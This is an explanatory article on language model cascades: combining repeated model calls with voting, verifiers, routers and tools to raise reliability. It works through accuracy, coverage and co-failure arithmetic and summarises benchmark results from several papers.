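# Language model cascades: combining model calls, verifiers and tools for reliability

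## What is a language model cascade?

A language model cascade is a program that makes several calls to a language model, runs the outputs through checks or tools, and uses a rule to decide what to pass on and what to return. A small cascade might ask a model for ten solutions to a programming problem, run tests on each, and return the first that passes. Larger ones split a long task into steps and check each step before starting the next. Developers build cascades mainly to get correct results more often than a single call would.

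A single call to a language model is not always reliable because the answer is sampled at random. Given an input, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is usually a word or part of a word. The software picks a token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats. The finished answer is one sample from a distribution of possible answers, so the same question can get a correct answer on one call and an incorrect answer on the next. The probability that one sampled answer is correct is the single-attempt accuracy, p, which benchmark tables usually list as pass@1.

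Even a p close to 1 can be too low when every call has to succeed. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 elementary prompts, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The prompts form 136 families of four, each an original and three variants with the same logic. The team sampled six answers to every prompt from each model and used the counts to estimate the chance that four tries at each prompt in a family, sixteen in all, would all succeed. GPT-6.2 Astra, the best of the 18, had a p of 97.8% and a 92.4% chance of sixteen successes. Claude Opus 5.5 had 91.2% and 63.0%, and the small Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite had 68.7% and 18.6%. All three were almost certain to get at least one of the sixteen right. The team kept only prompts that some model in an earlier panel had failed at least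 once, so these failure rates are probably higher than in everyday use. The prompts were fairly easy for people, and a single human rater answered 90.8% of the originals correctly.

If Astra's tries were independent, each with a 97.8% chance of success, all sixteen would succeed only about 70% of the time (0.978 to the sixteenth power). Astra did much better because it failed a few prompts nearly every time and almost never failed the rest. Its coverage, the probability that at least one of N sampled answers is correct (also called pass@N), was 97.9% at four tries, a tenth of a point above p, so retrying would fix almost none of its failures. Flash-Lite's coverage rose to 83.6% at four tries. Averaging over all the models, Kelly and colleagues attribute about half of the shortfall in the sixteen-success score to prompts that a model failed on all six tries, and half to prompts that it failed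 only some of the time.

Engineers met this problem in hardware long before language models. In *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, lectures given in January 1952 and published in 1956, the mathematician John von Neumann (1952) asked how to build a reliable machine from parts that sometimes fail. He treated error as "an essential part of the process under consideration". His parts were idealised relays or neurons. One of his remedies was the majority organ, which outputs whatever most of its inputs carry. Another was multiplexing, which sends each signal down a bundle of lines instead of one. *Lectures on Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms* (Leverentz and Thomas, 2018) summarises his result that, with enough redundancy, the probability of error can go to zero if each part errs rarely enough.

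In his analysis, a machine with a single output line cannot be more reliable than the last organ feeding that line. This also applies to cascades, where the last organ is often the verifier that picks the answer. His analysis also assumes that parts fail independently, which is a poor assumption for language models. In one family of spatial puzzles in Humanity's First Exam, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. Models failed that variant in 78 of 108 tries, compared with 11 failures on the other three prompts combined.

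### Cascades as probabilistic programs

The name comes from *Language Model Cascades*, a workshop paper by Dohan, Xu and colleagues at Google (2022), which defined a cascade as "a probabilistic program that includes string-valued random variables, sampled from an LM". According to the paper's project page, a probabilistic program is an ordinary program with two extra instructions. The first draws a random value from a distribution. The second declares that a value has been observed, after which only runs consistent with that observation count. Older probabilistic languages mostly draw numbers, whereas a cascade draws text from a language model.

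The simplest interesting case is a model that writes out some reasoning before it answers. Let Q be the question, A the answer and T the "thought", the string of reasoning in between. Then

p(A | Q) = Σ_T p(A | T, Q) · p(T | Q)

The term p(T | Q) is the probability that the model writes the thought T when given the question, and p(A | T, Q) is the probability that it then gives the answer A. The sum runs over every possible thought. Suppose 70% of the thoughts the model writes for a question are sound and lead to the right answer 95% of the time, while the other 30% are unsound and lead to it 10% of the time. The probability of a right answer is then 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.10, or 69.5%. There are too many possible thoughts to compute the full sum, so every practical method approximates it from one or a few.

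Now let the reasoning have N steps, T_1 to T_N, and let a verifier give a verdict V_t on each step, with 1 for "correct". The program observes that every verdict is 1, and the distribution over answers becomes

p(A | Q, all V_t = 1) ∝ Σ_T [ ∏_t p(T_t | T_1…T_{t−1}, Q) · p(V_t = 1 | T_1…T_t, Q) ] · p(A | T_1…T_N, Q)

The product runs over steps t = 1 to N. Each step contributes the probability that the model writes it, given the question and the steps before it, times the probability that the verifier approves it. The last factor is the probability of the answer given the whole chain. The sign ∝ means "proportional to". Dividing the right-hand side by its total over all answers gives probabilities that add up to one.

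Suppose the verifier in the single-step example above approves 90% of sound thoughts and 20% of unsound ones. Runs with an approved thought and the right answer make up 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.6045 of all runs, and runs with an approved thought make up 0.69. Accuracy among approved runs is therefore 87.6%, up from 69.5%, with the same model. Accuracy improves only because the verifier approves sound thoughts more often than unsound ones. A verifier that approved 90% of both would not change the answer distribution.

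The direct way to apply such a condition is rejection sampling, which runs the program repeatedly and discards every run in which a verdict is 0. The computation needed grows quickly with the number of checks. If 69% of runs pass each check and the checks are independent, about 2.4% pass all ten. Dohan and colleagues named efficient inference, finding the passing runs without generating all the others, as the core technical challenge.

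They also showed that several techniques from separate papers are short programs of this kind:

- Step-by-step reasoning, or chain of thought, draws a thought and then an answer given that thought. It is the first formula with one sampled T in place of the sum.
- Voting draws many pairs of thought and answer and returns the commonest answer, which is a rough estimate of where the sum is largest.
- A verifier adds the variable V. The program draws K candidates, computes for each the probability that V = 1, and returns the candidate with the highest.
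- Selection-inference alternates two prompts. One picks a subset of the known facts, the other derives a new fact from that subset, and the program adds the new fact to the list. Whether to stop is itself a value drawn from the model.
- Tool use puts an ordinary function call, to a calculator or a web browser for instance, between two draws. The program feeds the result into the text that the next draw depends on.

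The scheme even covers STaR, a training method that fine-tunes a model on its own successful reasoning, by treating it as a way to fill in unobserved reasoning steps.

In the paper's one experiment, LaMDA, a 137-billion-parameter Google model from 2022, played both roles in a game of Twenty Questions. Alice knew a concept, such as "apple", and answered yes or no to Bob's questions. The program sampled 50 conversations for each of 40 concepts. It rejected a run if Bob's turn was not a question, and it stopped after ten questions rather than twenty. LaMDA solved 29% of the tasks. (The appendix lists 11 solved concepts out of 40, which is 27.5%.) Dohan and colleagues tested only rejection sampling and did not compare the program with any alternative, so the experiment shows that such a program can run but provides little evidence of how much cascading helps.

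The transcripts are more informative than the score. In a failed run on "television", Bob's call asked whether the concept was a game and Alice's call answered yes. Bob then asked several questions about board games and cards before running out of turns, because the wrong answer was in the shared text and every later draw depended on it. In a run on "love" that was scored as a win, Bob asked whether the concept was abstract, "such as love or happiness". The program accepted this example as a guess because it counted a win whenever the word appeared in Bob's question.

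### What later languages add

PPDL, a language from IBM and French collaborators, made it easy to try most of the inference methods that Dohan and colleagues left untested. In *PPDL*, Mandel, Baudart and colleagues (2026) call it the first probabilistic language for flows of model and tool calls, although the Python-based one dates from 2022. A PPDL program states the steps once, with no loops for repeated sampling. Its new instruction, "factor", adds a number to the current run's score. The number may come from a rule, such as a count of warnings from a code checker, or from a model that judges whether a plan is correct. A factor of minus infinity rules the run out, which reproduces the all-or-nothing verdict of the formula above.

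The user then chooses whether and how to use the scores, without changing the program. Majority voting ignores them. Importance sampling lets all runs finish and weights each answer by the exponential of its score. Particle filtering uses the scores while the runs are still going, dropping low-scoring runs at each factor and replacing them with copies of better ones. Each method outputs a set of answers with probabilities, so the user can see how close the top answers are in probability.

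Mandel and colleagues describe five runs of a program that writes code for the centered hexagonal numbers. Three runs produced the same wrong formula and one produced the right one, so voting would have returned the wrong formula. A model acting as judge had scored the plan behind the right formula far higher, and importance sampling gave that formula a probability of 0.9999.

Their benchmark results were less uniform. On a set of basic Python problems, IBM's granite4-small scored 69.7% both from a single run and with voting over five runs, and 80.5% with importance sampling. Coverage, the share of problems that at least one of the five runs solved, was 92.0%. On harder contest problems, gpt-oss-20b scored 20.8% from a single run and 8.0% with importance sampling. Coverage was 40.2%, so the scores often led the program to choose a wrong answer when a right one was available.

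Gains were steadier with better information. The team compared three methods on 244 mathematics problems for Rocq, a proof assistant that checks formal proofs, with the budget fixed at a million tokens. One run that kept repairing its proof solved 72.7 problems on average. Forty parallel runs solved 87.7, and forty runs under particle filtering, which scored each run by its number of remaining errors, solved 95.0.

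Scoring a chain of reasoning by multiplying the likelihoods of its steps penalises longer chains. Richardson, Feng and colleagues' *CoTs as Tractable Probabilistic Programs* illustrates this with a second recent language, Copper, which treats each reasoning step as a true-or-false variable with its own probability and computes the probability of an answer exactly. In one example, a model reasons both ways about whether a sea kayak fits into a normal car. The "no" chain has three steps, with likelihoods 0.839, 0.99 and 0.951, and the "yes" chain has two, with 0.921 and 0.92. The steps for "no" are slightly likelier on average, but their product is 0.79, against 0.85 for "yes". A cascade that ranks candidates this way will tend to prefer short reasoning whether or not it is better.

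### The cheap-first cascade

"Cascade" also has a narrower meaning, which is the usual one in work on the cost of running models. *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (2026) describes a typical setup in which a program queries a small, cheap model first and calls a larger one only if the first answer looks doubtful. AutoMix, for example, has the small model check its own answer and uses the resulting confidence to decide whether to call the large model. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) credits FrugalGPT, which learns confidence thresholds over a set of commercial models, with making the pattern popular. *READY or Not* (2026) traces the pattern further back, to cost-sensitive cascades in detection.

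A cheap-first cascade is also a language model cascade in the broad sense, since it combines two models, a confidence check and an if-statement. Its designers usually want the large model's quality for less money, whereas a cascade built for reliability may cost many times as much as a single call. A cheap-first cascade also differs from a router, which picks one model before anything is generated and runs only that one. The cascade runs the small model on every query, and runs it k times if the confidence check needs k samples. Suppose the small model costs a tenth as much as the large one and 40% of queries go on to the large one. With one sample, the average query costs 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.5 of a large call. With five samples, it costs 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9, so most of the saving is lost.

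### Generators, verifiers and two measures of success

In either kind of cascade, the call that produces a candidate answer is the generator. A verifier is anything that accepts, rejects or scores a candidate, such as a trained model, a prompted model, a test suite or a proof checker. Mandel and colleagues avoid the term "verifier" because it suggests a check that is never wrong, and most verifiers make mistakes, but it is the common term. A verifier's true-accept rate, t, is the probability that it accepts a correct answer, and its false-accept rate, f, is the probability that it accepts a wrong one. An exact checker, such as a proof checker, has f = 0 for the question as formally stated.

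In an example with invented numbers, a generator with p = 80% produces one candidate for each of 1,000 questions, and a verifier with t = 90% and f = 30% checks each candidate.

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 720 | 80 | 800 |
| Wrong answers | 60 | 140 | 200 |
| Total | 780 | 220 | 1,000 |

Precision is the share of returned answers that are correct, which here is 720 of 780, or 92.3%. Yield is the share of all questions for which the program returns a correct answer, which is 720 of 1,000, or 72%. Precision equals pt / (pt + (1 − p)f), and yield for a single pass equals pt. The verifier raises precision about twelve points above p but lowers yield eight points below p.

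The change in precision is easiest to follow in odds. Before the check, the odds that an answer is right are 4 to 1. Acceptance multiplies them by t/f, which is 3 here, and makes them 12 to 1. If t equals f, acceptance leaves the odds unchanged and the verifier is no use, however often it accepts correct answers. Since t cannot exceed 1, a single pass through a verifier can never raise yield above p. To do better, the program has to do something further with the 220 questions whose answers it rejected, and the simplest option is to ask them again.

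## How much is gained by asking several times, or asking several models?

Asking a model again draws another sample from the same distribution of answers, so the program needs a rule for choosing among the candidates. The simplest rule is voting, which needs no verifier. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) introduced this rule for step-by-step reasoning in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* and called it self-consistency.

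The program counts only the final answers. Wang and colleagues expected this to work because a problem usually has several valid routes to its one right answer, while faulty reasoning tends to lead to different wrong answers. Google's PaLM-540B scored 74.4% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, with 40 samples per question, compared with 56.5% for a single response that took the most likely token at every step. The much weaker UL2-20B rose from 4.1% to 7.3%. Weighting each vote by the probability PaLM assigned to the response, adjusted for length, gave 74.1%, which was no better than a plain count.

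Voting requires answers that a program can check for a match, such as numbers or option letters. Forty essays would all differ, so each would get one vote.

### When more votes help and when they hurt

Suppose a question has two possible answers and each vote is independently right with probability p. With an odd number of votes K, the majority is right when more than half of the votes are:

P(majority right) = Σ_{k > K/2} C(K, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(K−k)

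Here C(K, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the K votes are right. If p = 0.7 and there are five votes, the probability that exactly three are right is 10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² = 0.309, that exactly four are right is 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 = 0.360, and that all five are right is 0.7⁵ = 0.168. These add up to 0.837, so taking five votes raises accuracy from 70% to about 84%. As the number of votes grows, accuracy approaches 100%.

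By the same formula, voting lowers accuracy when p is below one half. At p = 0.4, five votes give an accuracy of 0.317, and adding more votes brings it closer to zero. With more than two possible answers, a large enough vote is right if the right answer is the most common one, even when p is below one half. *Are More LM Calls All You Need?* (Chen, Davis and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from a fact-checking benchmark. GPT-3.5 gave the right verdict on one claim 34% of the time and a particular wrong verdict 56% of the time, so a large enough vote always returns the wrong verdict.

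A real set of questions contains both kinds. Suppose half have p = 0.9 and half have p = 0.4, again with two possible answers:

| Votes | Questions with p = 0.9 | Questions with p = 0.4 | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.400 | 0.650 |
| 3 | 0.972 | 0.352 | 0.662 |
| 5 | 0.991 | 0.317 | 0.654 |
| 7 | 0.997 | 0.290 | 0.644 |
| No limit | 1 | 0 | 0.500 |

Three votes are slightly better than one, but seven are worse than one. Chen and colleagues found this rise and fall in practice and attributed it to the mix of easy and hard questions.

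The turning point comes from looking at what two extra votes do. They can change the result only if the first K votes split as closely as possible, with a margin of one, and both new votes go to the losing side. Write M = (K + 1)/2 for the size of the narrowest majority. Subtracting the chance of a switch from right to wrong from the chance of a switch from wrong to right gives

change in accuracy = C(K, M) · [p(1 − p)]^M · (2p − 1)

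The last factor makes the change positive when p is above one half and negative when it is below. The middle factor shrinks with more votes, and it shrinks faster for the easy questions, where p(1 − p) is 0.09, than for the hard ones, where it is 0.24. Going from one vote to three raises accuracy by 7.2 points on the easy questions and lowers it by 4.8 on the hard ones. Going from three to five raises it by another 1.9 points on the easy questions and lowers it by another 3.5 on the hard ones.

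Chen and colleagues also found that GPT-3.5's accuracy on 500 fact-checking questions rose and then fell as the number of calls increased from 2 to 1,000. With other mixtures of easy and hard questions, accuracy falls and then rises. More votes therefore don't always improve accuracy, but developers can usually estimate where it peaks by testing a small set of questions with known answers.

### Coverage, and why uneven difficulty slows it

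Voting returns the commonest answer even when a rarer candidate is right. Coverage measures what a perfect choice among the candidates would achieve. One sample fails with probability 1 − p, and N independent samples all fail with probability (1 − p)^N, so for a single question

coverage = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Repeated samples from one model are independent in the sense this formula requires, because the software draws each one afresh. But p differs from question to question, and the formula overestimates coverage if p is an average. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) shows how large the error can be, using Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model from 2024, on 128 competition problems from the MATH benchmark. The model's average p was 27%, which would give 96% coverage at ten tries if every problem were equally hard. Calculating coverage from each problem's own success rate gives 61%, because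 the model almost never solved 44 of the 128.

In an extreme case, half of the questions have p = 0.54 and the other half have p = 0. The average is still 0.27, but coverage can never exceed 50%, because extra tries soon solve nearly all of the first half and can't solve any of the second. In general, (1 − p)^N is a convex function of p, so for any N above one, spreading the same average p unevenly over the questions lowers coverage.

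Iyengar's samples came from Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, who drew 10,000 answers to each problem. They estimated coverage at smaller numbers of tries by asking how often a random subset would miss every correct answer. If C of N samples are correct, the estimate for k tries is

1 − C(N − C, k) / C(N, k)

where the fraction is the share of all k-sample subsets that contain no correct answer. With two correct samples out of ten, the estimate for five tries is 1 − 56/252, or 77.8%.

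Llama's coverage on MATH was 82.9% at 100 tries and 98.44% at 10,000. Brown and colleagues found that many such curves roughly follow log(coverage) = a · N^b, where a and b are fitted numbers, both negative in practice. Fitted only to Llama's coverage at one try (27%) and ten tries (61%), this formula predicts 83.0% at 100 tries and 97.4% at 10,000, close to the measured values. Coverage keeps rising for a long time, but each further gain requires multiplying the number of samples.

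Few of Llama's correct answers to GSM8K problems appear to be lucky guesses among 10,000 tries. Brown and colleagues read 105 of the correct responses and judged the reasoning sound in more than 90% of them. On the five problems Llama solved least often, the reasoning was sound in 11 of 15 responses, and three of the other four were for a problem whose official answer was wrong.

Without a way to recognise the right answer, most of this coverage goes unused. Majority voting over the same MATH samples stayed near 43%, according to Iyengar, while coverage reached 98%. Brown and colleagues also tried a reward model, a model trained to score responses, both alone and combined with voting. The largest improvement among the three methods between 100 and 10,000 samples was from 40.50% to 41.41%. Voting levels off because a right answer that turns up once in a thousand samples never becomes the most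 common one. Its accuracy is limited to the share of problems on which the right answer is already the model's most likely answer.

When a program can test each candidate, a task is solved if any attempt is correct. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues with test suites, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time solved 43%. These 2024 models had a great deal of room to improve, but retrying barely improved GPT-6.2 Astra's results on Humanity's First Exam.

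### Do different models fail on different questions?

A question that one model almost never solves may be easy for another. But models often make the same mistake, so their failures are not independent. If they were, two models with 80% accuracy each would both fail on only 4% of questions, and ten such models would all fail on one in ten million.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong option when both are wrong. On Helm, a Stanford leaderboard with 71 models and four-option questions, the rate was 60%, compared with 33% if they chose wrong options at random. Among 349 models on a HuggingFace leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, it was 42.3%, compared with 12.7% at random. The rate was higher for models from the same company. It was also higher for more accurate models, even when they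 came from different companies and had different architectures, so the models a developer would most like to combine make the most similar errors. Faulty answer keys may account for part of this. The Helm questions come from MMLU, a benchmark with known labelling errors, and two accurate models that both give the true answer to a mislabelled question are counted as sharing a mistake.

Shared wrong answers do more damage to a vote than scattered ones, because they can add up to a majority. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested this with 15 models. The best scored 90.5%, and a majority vote of all 15 scored 84.3%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

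Mixing models also adds less coverage than it would if the models failed independently. Iyengar compared Llama-3-8B-Instruct with Google's Gemma-7B on the 128 MATH problems and found a correlation of 0.80 between their success rates. On 38 of the problems, both models succeeded less than 5% of the time. Splitting the samples between the two would have gained about 5 points if their failures had been independent, but the actual gain was 1.6.

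### The co-failure ceiling

A program that chooses among the models' answers can be right on at most 1 − β of the questions, however it chooses, where the co-failure rate β is the share of questions that every model in the pool gets wrong.

1. On a question that every model gets wrong, any rule that returns one of their answers returns a wrong answer.
2. Such questions make up a share β of the total, so the accuracy of the rule is at most 1 − β.

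The limit applies to votes, routers, cheap-first cascades and verifiers that select from the pool, but not to a program that writes a new answer from the candidates. Drawing more samples from each model adds candidates, which can lower β. If the best single model has accuracy a, choosing among the candidates can add at most (1 − β) − a.

In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Josef Chen (2026) credits the limit to older work on combining classifiers and measures it on current models. The largest pool had 67 models from 21 providers, ranging from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to small open-weight models. It left out "thinking" variants, which probably lowered the scores. The questions covered competition mathematics (MATH-500), graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond) and competitive programming. Each β is based on the questions that every model in the pool had answered.

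| Task | Models | Questions | All models wrong | β (95% interval) | Best single model | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 67 | 330 | 17 | 5.2% (3.0–8.1%) | 83.6% | 94.8% |
| Programming | 18 | 63 | 5 | 7.9% (2.6–17.6%) | 82.5% | 92.1% |
| GPQA, multiple choice | 52 | 130 | 0 | 0% (up to 3%) | 84.6% | 100% |
| GPQA, free response | 18 | 79 | 10 | 12.7% (6.2–22.0%) | 77% (of 11 models) | 87.3% |

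On MATH-500, a perfect choice among the 67 answers would score 11.2 points higher than the best model. The intervals are wide because there were so few questions that no model answered correctly, and a few wrong official answers would change β noticeably. In Brown and colleagues' GSM8K data, the only problem that Llama-3-70B-Instruct failed to solve in 10,000 tries had a wrong official answer.

The two GPQA rows use the same source of questions, but the free-response version removes the answer options. Five judge models compared each free-response answer with the official one. On the models and questions common to both versions, average accuracy fell from 66% to 51% without the options, and β on the 79 questions rose from about zero to 12.7%. β is 24.1% if all five judges must agree that an answer is right, and 3.8% if one is enough.

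Guessing explains much of the difference between the formats. Ten models that guess at random among four options will all be wrong only 5.6% of the time, so in a large pool some model nearly always picks the right answer. A program can make little use of a lucky guess, because nothing distinguishes it from the wrong guesses. For the same reason, the 98.4% in the Colombian law test, which was also multiple choice, probably overstates what the 15 models knew between them.

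According to Iyengar's figures, all 175 systems submitted to SWE-bench Verified, a 500-issue software benchmark, failed to resolve the same 26 issues. Even a perfect method of choosing among their answers would therefore resolve at most 94.8% of the issues.

### Why pairwise correlation understates β

Developers often judge a pool by its average pairwise error correlation, which measures how much more often two models fail together than independent models would. Chen shows that this number cannot determine β once there are three or more models. Consider two pools of three:

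- In pool A, no model is wrong on a quarter of the questions, and exactly two are wrong on the rest, with each pair equally common.
- In pool B, exactly one model is wrong on three quarters of the questions, with each model equally common, and all three are wrong on the rest.

In both pools, each model is wrong half the time and any two are wrong together a quarter of the time, so every pairwise correlation is zero. But β is zero in pool A and 25% in pool B.

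Real pools resemble a mixture of two kinds of question. Suppose that all models fail on a share π of questions, for instance because the problem needs an idea that none of them has, and that they fail independently with probability α on the rest. For m models,

β = π + (1 − π) · α^m

With π = 5% and α = 20%, two models both fail on 8.8% of questions. Ten models all fail on almost exactly 5%, and adding more cannot bring the rate below 5%. A Gaussian copula, a standard statistical model, has no such floor when fitted to pairs, and predicts that β keeps falling towards zero.

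On MATH-500, this standard statistical model predicted a β of 2.1%, but the measured value was 5.2%, about 2.5 times as high (90% interval 1.7 to 3.4). Fitting each pair separately raised the prediction only to 2.3%. The model did not underestimate β for pools of two, but for larger pools the underestimate grew steadily with pool size. Chen warns that using the ordinary correlation between right and wrong marks, instead of one suited to yes-or-no data, inflates the apparent discrepancy to a factor of 32. The practical advice is to count the questions that every model fails, which requires one set of graded questions and no statistical model.

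### How much of the possible gain can a router capture?

A low β leaves room for improvement, but a router still has to pick a model that answers correctly. Chen trained and tested routers on a smaller pool of 15 models, using a mix of four established benchmarks. The best single model scored 92.3% and a perfect router would have scored 96.7%, so routing could add at most 4.4 points.

A router that used a simple classifier, based on the words and subject of each question, scored 90.6% on held-out questions, against 90.1% for the best single model. It captured 9% of the possible gain, with an interval from −67% to 50%. Two other routers did worse than always using the best model. A stronger predictor of each model's success captured −9% of the possible gain, and a classifier trained to name the best model directly captured −127%. The fourth router, GPT-5-mini, was given the question and a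 description of every model's strengths. It chose the best single model every time, so it gained nothing.

Chen concludes that when strong models disagree, a question's text is little help in predicting which one will be right. Chen may be right, but the mix had only 480 questions, so half a point is two or three questions. A router trained on far more data might do better. Chen trained no router on the 67-model pool, whose prompts were not available, so we don't know how much of the 11.2 points on MATH-500 a router could capture.

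Voting did worse than routing. Two weaker models that agree on a wrong answer can outvote a stronger one. Chen tried all 455 groups of three from the 15 models. On average, the majority vote scored 2 points below the group's best member on the mix of established benchmarks and 10 points below it on MMLU-Pro, which is harder.

### Mixing models or resampling the best one

Some programs have a model write a new answer from the candidates instead of choosing one. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities*, arranged several models in layers, with each model reading all the answers from the previous layer. Using only open-weight models, their program scored 65.1% on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 57.5% for GPT-4 Omni. In this benchmark, a GPT-4-based judge compares responses to everyday instructions with reference answers. The variety of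 models was a plausible explanation for the gain.

Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*, tested that explanation by replacing the six different models with six samples from the best of them, a method they called Self-MoA. On AlpacaEval 2.0, the best model alone scored 53.1. With the same model combining the answers, a two-layer mixture of all six scored 59.1 and Self-MoA scored 65.7. The weakest of the six scored 25.4 alone, so the mixture included some much worse answers.

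Li and colleagues then took three small models, one each for general knowledge, code and mathematics. Six samples from the right specialist for each task beat all 13 mixtures they tried, averaging 3.8 points more than the best mixture over the three tasks. This comparison favours Self-MoA because it requires knowing the type of task in advance. When a single model had to handle all three tasks, two of the mixtures beat it, but only by 0.17 and 0.35 points.

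Across about 70 mixtures, the average accuracy of the members and the diversity of their answers both predicted the result, but accuracy mattered more. On mathematics, an increase of one standard deviation in accuracy predicted a gain of 4.7 points, compared with 2.8 for diversity. Diversity helps when it doesn't lower accuracy, but adding a different model often means adding a worse one. Li and colleagues started by combining 30 answers from Qwen2-7B on general knowledge questions. Adding answers from an equally good Llama model raised the score by about 2 points, while adding answers from a model about 5 points weaker lowered it by more than 1.5.

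Later results fit this pattern only loosely. Chen compared three answers from the best model with three from different models of similar accuracy. Errors had a correlation of 0.80 between samples from the best model and 0.42 between different models, and the mixed group scored 2.7 points higher on average over 60 ways of splitting the data. On MATH-500 the advantage was 2.0 points and not statistically significant. *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026) reports that mixtures of models beat the best single model on formal logic questions with the same number of agents. *Mo' Models, Mo' Problems* (2026) reports that mixtures rarely beat their best member, and that the few that did came from a single family of models. It also reports that mixtures that would score high if the best answer were always chosen often brought no gain in practice.

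*When Agents Disagree* (2026) offers an explanation for the disagreement between the mixture-of-agents work and the Self-MoA reply. Both had a model write a combined answer, and neither varied how well the program picks out the good material. In an invented example, a mixed pool has an average accuracy of 70% and coverage of 95%, while repeated samples from the best model have 80% and 88%. A program that picks at random does better with the best model, 80% to 70%, but one that picks perfectly does better with the mixed pool, 95% to 88%. If accuracy rises linearly with picking skill in both cases, the two are equal when the program is 59% of the way from random to perfect picking.

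## How does a verifier pick the right answer from many?

The usual way of picking with a verifier is best-of-N, which has three steps:

1. The generator writes N candidates for the same question, with enough randomness that they differ.
2. The verifier gives each candidate a score.
3. The program returns the candidate with the highest score.

Only the order of the scores matters for picking an answer. A verifier that scores every candidate between 0.90 and 0.91 picks perfectly if the right answers score highest. Accuracy can't exceed coverage, the share of problems with at least one right candidate. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) calls the difference between coverage and accuracy the generation-verification gap.

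Researchers often measure a verifier by its pairwise accuracy, the probability that it scores a right answer above a wrong answer to the same question. Picking from a larger pool is harder, because the right answer has to beat every wrong one. Suppose that one of five candidates is right, and that the scores of right and wrong answers follow normal curves of equal width. The right answer then wins with probability

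∫ φ(x − d) · Φ(x)⁴ dx

where φ is the normal density, Φ is its cumulative probability, and d is the average lead of right answers over wrong ones, in standard deviations. A pairwise accuracy of 77.5% corresponds to d = 1.07, and the verifier picks the right answer about 52% of the time. A random choice would pick it 20% of the time.

### Verifiers trained on labelled solutions

In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI trained a verifier for the GSM8K word problems. They briefly fine-tuned a GPT-3 model on about 7,500 problems and had it write 100 solutions to each. A program marked a solution as right if its final answer matched the known answer, so no one had to read the roughly 750,000 solutions to label them. The team then trained a second model on the labelled solutions to predict the probability that a given solution was right.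 For each test problem, the first model wrote 100 solutions and the system returned the one with the highest predicted probability.

A 6-billion-parameter generator with a verifier of the same size slightly outperformed a 175-billion-parameter model that answered once. Cobbe and colleagues equate the gain to making the model about 30 times larger, though the generator had to write 100 solutions per problem and the verifier had to score them. The verifier brought no benefit when there were too few training problems. The team attributes this to the verifier learning the particular right answers before it learned to recognize sound reasoning.

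The team stopped fine-tuning the generator after two passes through the training data. Longer fine-tuning kept raising single-attempt accuracy, but coverage at 100 samples peaked within the first few passes and then fell sharply because the solutions became too alike.

Labels based on final answers also mark bad reasoning as correct when it happens to reach the right number. Cobbe and colleagues suspected that their verifiers often relied on fairly coarse cues, because a large generator with a small verifier did much better than a small generator with a large verifier. Accuracy rose with the number of candidates up to about 400 and then declined, as larger pools contained more wrong solutions that the verifier scored highly. Taking a vote among the answers of the highest-scoring candidates helped a little. This worked best with the top three to five of 100 candidates, and with about the top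 30 of 3,200.

### Scoring each step

A verifier trained on final answers has to infer where a wrong solution went wrong. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) instead paid people to label each step as positive, negative or neutral. They trained the verifier using the labels only up to the first mistake. The dataset has 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

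The resulting step verifier, also called a process reward model, estimates the probability that each step is correct. The solution's score is the product of these estimates. Ten steps at 0.98 each give a score of 0.82, but if one of them drops to 0.20, the score falls to 0.17. As in the sea-kayak example, multiplying the estimates also tends to give shorter solutions higher scores.

The verifier learned little from obvious mistakes, so the team mostly showed labellers solutions that had a wrong final answer but a high score from the current verifier. The verifier must have misjudged at least one step in each of these. In a smaller simulation, choosing solutions this way made the labels about 2.6 times as efficient.

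The generator, based on GPT-4, wrote 1,860 solutions to each of 500 MATH problems. The step verifier picked a right answer for 78.2% of the problems, compared with 72.4% for an outcome verifier (one trained on final answers) and 69.6% for majority voting. The two verifiers had been trained on different solutions, and the outcome verifier's training set was about ten times larger. For a controlled comparison, the team trained small verifiers on identical solutions, using the large step verifier in place of human labellers. Training on step labels gave better results at every training set size.

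On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 candidate answers per question, the step verifier scored 72.9%, the outcome verifier 63.8% and voting 61.3%. Although the outcome verifier beat voting overall, it scored 68.9% on the 45 calculus questions, where voting scored 80.0%.

Human labels are expensive, and later work mostly gets step labels from other sources. According to *LeanPRM* (2026), *Math-Shepherd* scores a step by sampling continuations from it. If six of eight continuations reach the known answer, for example, the step scores 0.75. *LeanPRM* takes labels from Lean, a proof checker, and uses them to train a verifier that reads proofs in ordinary language. The form of the verdict has also changed. *PRO-Step* (2026) credits GenPRM with having the verifier write out its reasons before it labels a step, which also identifies the error.

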